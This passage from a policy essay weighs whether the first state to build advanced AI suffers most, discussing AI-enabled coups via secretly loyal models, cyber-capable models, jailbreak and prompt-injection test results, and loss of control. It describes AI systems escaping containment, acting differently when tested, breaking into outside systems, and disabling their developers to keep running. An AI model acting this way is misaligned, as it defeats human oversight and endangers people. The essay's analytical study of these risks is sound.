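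### Visibility, speed and sabotage

Experts disagree about whether AI is easier to observe than a nuclear programme. Katzke and Futerman say that nobody could hide the data centres and electricity that a superintelligence project would need, while Kreps says AI offers few visible signs. They are largely talking about different things, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what the models inside it can do. Brundage doubts that outside signals alone could even show whether the computers were doing civilian or military work. Rivals would therefore attack the state that seemed furthest ahead, which might not be the actual leader.

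Kreps concludes that a fast and fairly open race would be safer than a slow and secret one. She thinks governments are most likely to misjudge each other in the period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close it is. In her view, similar uncertainty led to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She wants developers to reveal their test results and how much computing power they use, but not their designs.

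Kreps recognises that a state that is open about its progress may lose out to one that is not, and the leader has the most to reveal. Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. A fast race conducted in secret would combine the dangers of speed and secrecy.

The speed of AI progress also determines how long rivals have to attack. If a new system gave the leader dominance within days, rivals might not realise in time to attack. If progress took years, they would have time to attack, but also time to catch up. The leader is probably most exposed between these extremes, when rivals can see that they are losing and can still act.

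That period may last longer than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Mueller assumes that integrating AGI into armed forces and economies would take more than a few years. Fearon similarly stresses that a brilliant weapon design is useless until somebody builds the factories and trains the soldiers. If they are right, rivals could still attack the leading state after it had built the system.

An AI industry offers saboteurs many more targets than a single reactor does. Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves and the people who work on them. Some attacks would cost very little, and the attacker might be able to deny responsibility, which makes sabotage hard to deter with threats of punishment. If OpenAI's own agents could break into one of its research clusters, a foreign intelligence service could plausibly do the same.

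However, software is easier to replace than a reactor. Israel destroyed Iraq's only large reactor, but a developer can keep copies of a model in several places, and its researchers will remember how they trained it. A saboteur would have to do lasting damage to the supply of chips or electricity, or corrupt the model without anyone noticing. Such an attack is more likely to slow a large AI industry than to end it.

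Even a leader that nobody attacks may have to pay for protection. Mueller notes that guarding the many possible targets would be expensive and could slow the research, while leaving a few unguarded might make the rest of the effort pointless. He thinks the threat of retaliation may be cheaper, since the United States already spends heavily on deterring China. A follower would have similar costs if it feared attack by the leader. Mueller considers such an attack possible too, since a state that had developed AGI might use force to keep its advantage.

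China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach AGI first, steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. An attack would then destroy research that China hoped to exploit. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control AGI that a private company had built, and so be less afraid of it.

An attack on the leading state's AI might take place outside its territory. Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. China could cut off much of the American supply by blockading the island or destroying its chip factories. The United States would lose chips, but the people of Taiwan would suffer most of the immediate harm.

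## Deliberate use at home and abroad

Even if nobody attacks the leading state and its AI stays under control, its government, or whoever else commands the AI, may choose to use it in ways that harm people. Such harm supports the claim that the first developer is most at risk if the victims are mainly that state's own citizens, and counts against the claim if they are mainly foreigners.

### Ruling without soldiers or officials

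Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants, and these people sometimes refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check and let a small group, or even one person, seize power. They think such a takeover could happen in an established democracy, a danger that *The Manhattan Trap* also raised. Their argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, which was well beyond the AI available when they wrote.

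Such AI could replace a great many people. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have enough chips for about 10²³ calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as the brain, the company could run between 1 million (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³) human-level AI workers. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end, but even a million would let one person run a large organisation without employees.

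Whether this helps a plotter depends on whom the copies obey. They might openly obey one person. Heads of state often formally command the armed forces, which gives them a respectable reason to ask for military AI that follows their orders. Or the copies might be secretly loyal to someone. A chief executive could tell the company's AI to build such a loyalty into the next model, which would then build it into the one after that. The danger is greater if only a few people have access to the best AI, for example because a government has merged the leading projects.

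Davidson and colleagues describe six routes from there to power. The last column of the table lists the people the plotter would have to outmatch.

| Route | How it would work | Whom the plotter must outmatch |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | During a crisis, the armed forces hurriedly adopt AI that obeys one leader, who later orders it to seize the government | Nobody, once the forces have adopted it |
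| Secret loyalty | An executive's AI passes a hidden loyalty from model to model until one of them runs military systems | Inspectors who check the models |
| Hacking | Officials with sole access to the best hacking AI take over some military systems and disable the rest | The armed forces' own security staff |
| Secret army | AI and robots design and build weapons without human workers who might report it | The armed forces |
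| False advice | Officers hack the AI that advises the forces, and it tells everyone that a coup has already succeeded | Other officers |
| Gradual takeover | A head of state replaces officials with loyal AI, prosecutes opponents selectively and finally dissolves the legislature | Political opponents |

A plotter would need only part of the army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because the rest of the forces stayed out of the way. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An AI system would have that loyalty only if someone had built it in.

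The people in the last column are all citizens of the country concerned. A plotter needs better AI than his fellow citizens have, and it hardly matters whether another country has even better AI. The ruler of a follower state could take several of these routes with bought or copied AI. The leading state has one extra weakness, because opponents of a coup there could not get AI as good as the government's from abroad. In a follower state, they might be able to download a foreign model that matched the government's.

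Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how many leaders would attempt a coup. They recommend, among other things, that no single person should command enough military AI to stage one, that armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and that legislators and outside auditors should have access to advanced models. Some of these measures conflict with protecting a lead from theft. A government worried about spies will want fewer people to have access to its best model, which makes it easier for those few to use it against everyone else.

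### Repression in China and elsewhere

A government already in power can use the same methods to stay there. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes armed drones that could follow every citizen, and surveillance that could identify everyone who disagrees with the government, even those who had never openly said so. He argues that today's autocracies are limited because they need people to carry out their orders, and there are some orders most people will not follow.

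China worries him most because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state that already uses AI, including against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. But he concedes that the Chinese people are "most likely to suffer" from this repression and have no say in what their government does.

Amodei considers China second to the United States in AI. If he is right about who would suffer, the worst repression would take place in a follower state. It could spread, because China exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. Amodei also mentions undemocratic countries that host large data centres without building leading models. Their governments could seize the data centres and run somebody else's AI on them.

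If China developed the capability first, that would add fairly little to the danger for its citizens. Anthropic's worry about rapid Chinese adoption implies that slightly weaker models may be good enough, and a police force does not need the world's best model to monitor people who have only their phones.

The strongest objection to these fears is that AI may not be very good at finding dissidents. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that real opponents of a government are rare, so even an accurate system will mostly accuse innocent people. In their example, a system is 99 per cent accurate and 1 person in 10,000 is a real opponent. Among a million people, it would flag 99 of the 100 real opponents, along with 9,999 innocent people. Only about 1 in 100 of those flagged would be a real opponent.

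The police could make the system less sensitive, but they would miss more real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian think better technology cannot remove this trade-off, because people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and local officials manipulate the data to please their superiors. During the pandemic, China gave people a green, yellow or red health code that determined where they could go. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. Anger at the restrictions grew until protests broke out in several cities, and the government suddenly dropped most of the rules.

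The arithmetic is less reassuring if checking takes little effort. If the police gave everyone flagged a second test that was just as accurate and made independent mistakes, they would be left with about 98 real threats and 100 innocent people. In practice, two tests based on the same data would often make the same mistakes, so the second test would help less. But a government with millions of AI workers could investigate each case in far more detail than human police can today.

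The objection also concerns finding opponents, whereas Davidson and colleagues worry mainly about who carries out the orders. Iran installed cameras to identify women who broke its dress code, but the cameras didn't stop the women or prevent the mass protests of January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived through extreme violence, with help from foreign militias, and more than 30,000 people may have died. It still needed thousands of people willing to shoot. If AI could replace them, a government could survive even if its surveillance worked badly.

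Democracies could misuse AI too. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Amodei would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely, and fears a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests new laws or even a constitutional amendment. He notes that safeguards against armies and intelligence services turning on their own citizens are already eroding in some democracies. If those safeguards failed in the United States, the first developer's citizens would be the victims, but he considers that less likely than repression in China.

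### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

A government can repress its own people without threatening anyone else's. One critic of Amodei's essay argued that what matters about a country with powerful new weapons is whether it is aggressive, and that an autocracy is not necessarily aggressive. This distinction is sound, and it weakens one common argument for racing. Repression in China does not by itself make a Chinese lead dangerous to Americans, even if it appalls them.

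Amodei thinks that if one country's military had sole control of very powerful AI, it would constantly outsmart other countries, as humans would outsmart mice in a war. This applies to any country that gets far enough ahead, including a democracy. The United States, a democracy, was the first country to develop nuclear weapons and is the only one to have used them in war.

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, dropped one on Hiroshima three weeks later and dropped another on Nagasaki on 9 August. Estimates of the death toll by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Even the lowest is about seven times the highest figure derived earlier for deaths from thyroid cancer after the Nevada tests. For nuclear weapons, deliberate use abroad was therefore probably far deadlier than accidents at home, and most of the victims lived in a country that was far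 from having a bomb. The victims included thousands of Koreans, many of whom the Japanese had brought to Japan as labourers.

Some of this harm might have happened anyway. The two countries were already at war, and American planes had killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March with ordinary incendiary bombs. The United States also kept its monopoly for four more years without using another bomb against anyone. Having a new weapon first seems to have been dangerous to others mainly because its owner was at war.

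States use hacking tools in peacetime. The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, mostly in countries the United States was at peace with. The state that develops AI first is therefore much more likely to use it to break into foreign computers than to use a weapon like the atomic bomb. Each break-in would usually do far less harm than such a weapon, and the victims might never learn of it.

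### Mythos Preview and China's infrastructure

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, which was meant to help them defend their software. The model can find software flaws by itself and combine several of them into one attack.

The company decided who could search their own systems for flaws first. Everyone else had to wait for the partners to repair shared software, or for someone to release a similar model. Patches for a browser help users everywhere, but they don't fix software that only a Chinese bank or power company uses. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

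China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, made a similar complaint in September. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws in large numbers and carry out complex attacks automatically, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

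Chen runs an intelligence service and has reasons to emphasise foreign threats. He also left out China's own hacking. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. But Western governments share Chen's general concern. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that the most advanced AI could reshape cyber operations within months. Reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, but nobody has yet seen a proportionate rise in attacks. The evidence so far shows that China is exposed but doesn't show that it has been harmed, though a government using such a model for espionage would try to hide any evidence of harm.

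Chen's first concern was politics, and he accused "hostile forces" of using AI to spread rumours and stir up social divisions, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). The fear has some basis, since The Decoder reports that Amodei wants democracies to use their better AI to "win the information war" and weaken autocracies from within. Whether this would harm China depends on whether "China" means its people or the Communist Party. Fabricated rumours would hurt the people, but uncensored news might help them even if it threatened the Party. Chen treats a threat to the Party's rule as a threat to the country.

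A leading state can also use its position without attacking anybody. Business Standard reports that Chen expects countries ahead in AI to cite national security to justify controlling exports and monopolising technical standards. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Chen also sees a growing military disadvantage for countries that are behind. According to Agence France-Presse, he wrote that the recent war between the United States and Iran had shown that the more technologically advanced side now has the advantage on the battlefield.

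Chen's warning mirrors Anthropic's warning that a Chinese laboratory could build such a model first and China could use it against American infrastructure. Both can be right, because each describes what happens to the country that comes second. Following a hostile leader is therefore dangerous whichever of the two countries leads, and this danger counts against the net reading.

But the follower has had some access to the leader's technology, since a company that sells its AI around the world cannot easily confine the benefits to its home country. Chinese spies used Claude in the campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. In September 2026, the company described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. According to Martin, two of the group's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

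Defenders in the leading country don't always get the best tools. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the American company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the attack. NDTV reports that more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. GLM-5.2 would have been just as available to defenders elsewhere, such as a hospital in Kenya.

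### Checks on power and time without defences

Harm at home depends mainly on whether anyone can stop the people in charge. Courts, a free press and officials who refuse illegal orders protect citizens whether their country comes first or second in AI. They do much less for foreigners, who have no vote in the leading state. In 1945, most members of Congress did not know the atomic bomb existed until after the attack on Hiroshima.

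How long foreigners go without a defence matters more to them. Suppose that in each month of its lead, the leader has a 1 per cent chance of launching an attack that causes its rival a loss of 100. After six months, the rival's expected loss is about 6, the figure for deliberate use in the three-state example at the start. With a lead of four months, roughly how far open-weight models were behind the best ones in May 2026, it falls to about 4. With the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants the United States to secure, it rises to between 11 and 21. Anthropic says such a lead would give democracies breathing room, but it would also leave China exposed to attack for up to two years.

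The same example shows how large the danger at home would have to be to outweigh this. Suppose a coup in the leading state would also cause a loss of 100, and that the state would face no coup risk if it came second. With a six-month lead, a coup risk of just over 4 per cent would make second place better. With a two-year lead, second place would be much more dangerous, so the coup risk would have to exceed 19 per cent. Davidson and colleagues would probably add that a longer lead also makes a coup more likely, since it gives a few people exclusive access for longer.

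How long targets go without a defence varies greatly between capabilities. Software attacks work until defenders repair the flaws. Japan had no defence against the atomic bomb. Pathogens are also hard to stop, because they spread by themselves while vaccines and treatment take time to organise. But a state that released one could infect its own people, and Amodei thinks even dictatorships do not want massive biological attacks. A state is most likely to use a new capability against others when it can do so without being hurt in return, as the United States could in 1945.

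Foreigners also have a stake in the leading state's domestic checks on power. Davidson and colleagues warn that rapid progress might let one country dominate all the others. Whoever seized power there could then control the rest of the world, including countries that had kept their own courts and legislatures intact.

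## Whether loss of control depends on who builds the system

A government can use AI to stage a coup or attack a rival only if the AI obeys orders. If nobody could control the system, it might not matter which country had built it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, think loss of control does not depend on who builds the system. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth, no matter which group or country built it.

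The argument has three premises: nobody knows how to make a sufficiently capable AI system safe, a system that has escaped its makers' control has no loyalty to their country, and its effects would reach every other country too. If all three are true, the danger is the same whoever builds the system. Rendall and colleagues reason similarly but are less sure of the outcome. They warn that all of humanity may lose the race to AI unless the superpowers work together.

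If loss of control would be equally bad for everyone, whoever builds the system, then the first developer does not suffer most. As in the three-state example, such a loss supports neither the share reading nor the net reading.

### How hard control is

Companies shape an AI system's goals through training rather than writing them in directly. They do this partly by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some measure of what they want, and capable systems often find ways to score well that nobody intended. Even a good score doesn't show why a system behaved as it did, because a system that aims to help people and one that aims only to look helpful could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards.

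Testing provides limited reassurance because, as Rendall and colleagues note, the leading systems can often tell when somebody is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour as a result. A system could also be dangerous without being hostile. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humanity to ants whose nest is flooded for a hydroelectric project by an engineer who has nothing against ants.

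Chinese and American laboratories train their models in broadly the same way, so they face the same difficulty. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says the field has no robust means of steering a superintelligence, and expects loss of control by default if one arrives soon. It also rates the risk under four possible arrangements:

| Arrangement | Risk of loss of control, in MIRI's judgement |
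|---|---|
| The US government races for global dominance | High |
| Private companies develop AI under light regulation | High |
| States hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium |
| An international agreement halts the most advanced work | Low |

MIRI accepts that an American government project could impose safeguards centrally, but rates it no better than leaving the work to companies. On this view, the danger depends mainly on whether anything restrains the builders. However, MIRI's ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they don't cover a Chinese government project.

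Others are less certain that control would fail. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. They also quote a review from the same year by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none.

How much the builder's identity matters depends on how hard it is to control the system. If today's methods nearly always fail, a careful laboratory might have a 98 per cent chance of losing control and a careless one 99 per cent, so it would matter little which came first. If control is easy, both will probably succeed. The builder's identity matters most when the problem is moderately hard, so that careful developers usually solve it and careless ones often don't. Yudkowsky and Soares hold a view close to the first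 case, while many of their critics think the problem is easier.

### An AI without a country

Developers can train a model to favour their own country, but if the system stopped obeying them, there would be little reason to expect it to go on protecting that country. Some models do reflect the politics of the country where they were built. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. However, a model can repeat a government's opinions without being loyal to it.

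An escaped system might help its makers' rivals. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who suggested in a 2016 essay that such a system could send copies of its code to foreign governments that have little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

The first developer might also be the system's first target. Its engineers and officials would be best placed to switch the system off, so a system trying to keep running would have the most reason to disable them. The developing state would then be harmed first, but this would hardly increase its share of the total harm if the system overpowered everyone else a few weeks later.

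The premise that the effects would be global is plausible for a superintelligence, which could spread copies of itself through the internet as computer viruses do today. It is weaker for less capable systems.

### Failures that stay in one country

Suppose a country lets an AI system run its electricity grid, and the system resists correction long enough to wreck the transformers. That is loss of control, but the system may shut down when the grid fails, and other countries still have power.

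The victims would be the people who relied on the system, wherever its developer was based. CAISI's experiments with AI agents in a simulated office give some idea of this. The testers planted malicious instructions in material the agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over their users' login details.

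A hijacked agent follows its attacker's instructions, so hijacking is, strictly speaking, misuse rather than loss of control. But the main victim is the user, who may live anywhere. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms rose by nearly 1,000 per cent between January 2025 and CAISI's evaluation that autumn. A badly secured Chinese model could therefore harm a company in Brazil before it harmed anyone in China.

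Local failures could also change who suffers most. In the three-state example, the first developer's total loss was only one unit larger than the rival's. If local failures added more than one unit to the rival's loss and nothing to the first developer's, the rival would suffer the largest loss.

### Tests of Chinese and American models

The figures that Anthropic cites also come originally from CAISI's evaluation, in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests and the American models with 8 per cent. The requests used a jailbreaking technique, meaning that they were worded to get past a model's safeguards.

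CAISI is not a neutral party. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. That is no reason to reject the figures, but they cover only one technique and one Chinese company in 2025.

A newer result is more favourable to China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested the open-weight model that Hugging Face later used to analyse the attack on its servers. GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a public jailbreak. No publicly known hijacking attack worked on it, but when the testers developed new attacks for each model, these succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the American models.

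GLM-5.2 did worse on two other tests. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with hacking when the user states no malicious purpose.

The comparison is also slightly uneven. CAISI tested the American models through their companies' online services, with any extra filters that ordinary customers would face, but it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without such filters. The comparison is a fair test of what an attacker can get hold of, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully each company trained its model.

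American safeguards fail too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says its staff found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. But the time experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. The difference between countries is therefore one of degree, though a large difference may be enough to deter an amateur.

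Chinese companies have also published less about safety. Anthropic says that in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety tests, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Like the counts of incidents, this count is a better measure of how much companies disclose than of how careful they are.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies from several countries promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese signatory had kept its commitments, but that compliance was patchy worldwide. American companies have since published fuller plans, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* says these have "weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

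### Refusing a request and accepting correction

Most of these tests measure whether a model will help a person do harm. Loss of control is a different problem, since a model could resist being shut down by its operator whether or not it would help a criminal.

When a model refuses a malicious request, it disobeys its user because its developer trained it to. That does not show that it would let the developer retrain it or turn it off. To find out, testers would have to check whether the model stops when told, stays within the systems it has permission to use, and behaves the same way when it has no sign that anyone is watching.

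The evidence suggests that a model can reliably refuse harmful requests and still be hard to keep under control. American companies' models did well in CAISI's refusal tests, yet the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 came from some of the same companies. The Chinese model Kimi K3 also got out of an enclosure designed by the UK AI Security Institute, in a test by the American firm Frontier Security, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

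The two kinds of safety can also change at different rates. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety company, tracks models from 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It scores them on hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. The company's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, gave as its headline finding for early 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

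A state that compared itself with its rival by counting their models' refusals could therefore badly misjudge which of them was more likely to lose control. CAISI's figures are a reason to worry about criminals using Chinese models. They are at best indirect evidence about loss of control, and only because a company that neglects safeguards against misuse may also neglect safeguards against losing control.

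### Drexel and Kelley on China

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at CNAS, argued in a 2023 Foreign Affairs article that it matters which country builds the system. They said AI accidents are most likely to be severe in China, because its government is lax about technological hazards and handles crises badly. They expected the harm to spread well beyond China and compared the danger to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, in which a flawed reactor and operators' mistakes caused an accident and an authoritarian government's response made it worse.

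Drexel developed the argument in a 2024 CNAS report with Caleb Withers. They point to China's industrial accidents, its handling of COVID-19 and its censorship of information about things that go wrong. They also cite a 2022 survey that found the Chinese public more optimistic about AI than any other. They argue that states that believe they are slightly behind take the greatest risks to catch up.

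The Soviet cover-ups at Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk partly support the view that loss of control depends on who builds the system. A government that hid an AI accident in the same way might deprive everyone else of a warning while the problem was still small enough to fix.

But the argument combines the claim that Chinese institutions make laboratories more reckless with the claim that being behind does. If followers take more risks because they are behind, American laboratories would become the reckless ones as soon as China took the lead. The claim about institutions would still imply that Chinese laboratories were the greater risk, so the two claims would conflict.

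It is also unclear how hard China is trying to catch up. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the tight controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and say China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were racing to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says people associated with the United States have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. Anthropic, by contrast, says the Chinese government is highly motivated to become the leading AI power. Both could be right if China wants to lead in ordinary uses of AI but does not yet take superintelligence seriously.

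Chinese attitudes to AI safety have changed since Drexel and Kelley wrote. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework's list of principles begins with keeping humans in control. The framework recommends "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. In February 2026, a think tank under one of China's ministries extended its safety tests to frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Concordia AI also reports that China's AI regulator drew attention to loss of control in September.

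Sheehan and Singer do not conclude that China is now the more careful country. The framework is not binding, and Chinese tests for the most serious risks lagged behind American ones when they wrote. China's binding rules on AI have mostly aimed to control political content, and in 2025 its government still gave more weight to development than to risk. But Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

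Some observers distrust China's promises about AI safety. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, says those promises should be judged by the safety failures China has left unresolved. It describes Concordia AI as one of the well-connected groups that amplify the promises. Concordia AI's newsletter is therefore better evidence of what Chinese institutions have announced than of what they do.

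If Drexel and Kelley are right, the state that follows is little better off than the state that develops the capability first. The most likely victims of a local accident at a Chinese laboratory or in a Chinese power grid would be Chinese, but an uncontrolled superintelligence built in China would threaten Americans just as much as one built in the United States, perhaps with less warning.

### When a race lowers the danger

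If the risk of losing control depends on who builds the system, a government may think it has a duty to build it before a more careless rival does. An invented example shows when doing so would reduce that risk.

States X and Y could each build a superintelligence. X's government estimates the chance of a catastrophe for its own people. If X builds the system first, the estimated chance that X loses control of it is 10 per cent, and harmful use adds 2 percentage points because X's rulers might turn the system on their citizens. If Y builds it first, the chance of losing control is 14 per cent and harmful use adds 10 points.

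| | X builds first | Y builds first |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 10% | 14% |
| Harmful use | 2% | 10% |
| Total danger to X | 12% | 24% |

X would clearly prefer to be first. Without a race, however, it has only a 20 per cent chance of being first, and Y has an 80 per cent chance. The total danger is

(0.2 × 12%) + (0.8 × 24%) = 21.6%

If X starts a race, its chance of being first rises to 60 per cent. But both states hurry, and the chance of losing control becomes *L*, whichever of them wins. The danger is then

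0.6 × (*L* + 2%) + 0.4 × (*L* + 10%) = *L* + 5.2%

Racing is worse than not racing if *L* + 5.2% is more than 21.6%, or if *L* is above 16.4 per cent. Without a race, the average chance of losing control is 13.2 per cent, because Y is more likely to win. Racing therefore lowers X's total risk only if the hurry adds less than 3.2 percentage points to that average, since 3.2 points is how much racing reduces the risk of harmful use by Y.

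The next table shows how this margin changes with one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Average chance of losing control without a race | Racing is worse if *L* exceeds | Margin for hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 13.2% | 16.4% | 3.2 points |
| A race raises X's chance of being first only to 30% | 13.2% | 14.0% | 0.8 points |
| Y would use the system no more harmfully than X | 13.2% | 13.2% | None |
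| Y is as careful as X if neither races | 10.0% | 13.2% | 3.2 points |

The second row matters because Y can respond. If Y speeds up as much as X, X may take on nearly all the extra danger and gain very little. In the third row, X has no reason to race unless racing somehow makes the winner more careful.

The example assumes that a race removes X's advantage in safety. If X stayed 4 points safer than Y, both states' chances of losing control could rise by up to 4.8 points before racing became the worse choice. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, hoped for something like this when he argued in 2024 that a healthy American lead could give the country time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that he took for granted that the American government would want to use its lead that way.

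Yudkowsky and Soares would accept the arithmetic but reject the figures. If each state had a 95 per cent chance of losing control, it would hardly matter which of them won. They could avoid most of the danger only if neither built the system, an option the example leaves out.

X could also make Y safer by sharing its safety methods. If this cut Y's chance of losing control from 14 to 10 per cent, the total danger without a race would fall from 21.6 to 18.4 per cent. Racing could be less dangerous than that only if *L* stayed below 13.2 per cent. Rendall and colleagues think every state has a reason to share such methods, because no state benefits when its rival loses control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

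Chinese officials could fill in the same table with China as X. They might trust their own regulators more than American companies and fear American use of AI more than their own government's. Each side could then conclude from its own estimates that it has to race to keep everyone safe, though they can't both be more careful than the other.

Winning may not be enough in any case, because the loser can still build its own system later. If X builds one with a 10 per cent chance of losing control and Y then builds another with a 14 per cent chance, and the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one system escapes is

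1 − (0.9 × 0.86) = 22.6%

The answer is the same if Y goes first. If X wins, that reduces the danger only if X uses its lead to stop Y, make Y's system safer or build defences against it. Other builders could also pose a danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards AGI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most were presumably far from succeeding, but the least careful project that does succeed could endanger everyone.

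## Race models with private and shared harm

In the example of X and Y, Y's behaviour was largely fixed. In a real race, each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, suggests that whether states race depends partly on who suffers when a system fails.

### A two-state game

In this example with invented figures, two states can each race to build a dangerous capability or stay out. The winner gains 1 if its system works, but the system fails with a probability of 0.3, and a failure causes harm of 4. If both states race, each wins half the time. A state that loses or stays out gets 0, apart from any harm that a failure does to it.

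If harm is private, a failure hurts only the state whose system failed. Winning is then worth

(0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 4) = −0.5

If both states race, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of −0.25. A state that stays out gets 0. Neither state races, and this doesn't require them to trust each other.

If harm is shared, a failure costs both states 4, whoever built the system. A state whose rival is racing expects −1.2 even if it stays out, because it suffers from the rival's failures. If it joins the race, it faces the same risk but has an even chance of the prize:

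(0.5 × 0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 4) = −0.85

If the rival races, joining is better, but if the rival stays out, racing gives −0.5 and staying out gives 0. Each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

Private harm does not always prevent a race. Suppose a state also loses 1 whenever its rival wins safely, perhaps because the rival can then dominate it. With private harm, a state facing a racing rival now gets −0.6 by racing and −0.7 by staying out, so the trust dilemma returns.

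The table shows all four combinations. A state prefers to stay out if the probability that its rival stays out is above the value in the last column.

| Harm from a failure | Loss if the rival wins safely | Racing against a racing rival | Staying out against a racing rival | Confidence needed to stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | None |
| Shared | 0 | −0.85 | −1.2 | 41% |
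| Private | 1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | 17% |
| Shared | 1 | −1.2 | −1.9 | 58% |

Shared harm and fear of the rival's victory both make restraint harder, and together they make it harder still.

With shared harm, the size of the disaster does not affect how a state should respond to a racing rival. If the harm from a failure were 400 instead of 4, racing and staying out would both be far worse, but racing would still be better by 0.35. A larger disaster does, however, make racing alone much less attractive, so a state can stay out with less confidence that its rival will too. With harm of 400 and no loss from the rival's success, a state would stay out even if it thought its rival was only 1 per cent likely to do the same.

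This assumes that joining the race does not make a failure more likely. If the rival would take more care without a competitor, staying out could be the better choice. In the version where harm is shared and a state loses nothing if its rival succeeds, the rival would have to cut its chance of failure from 30 to about 21 per cent for staying out to be better.

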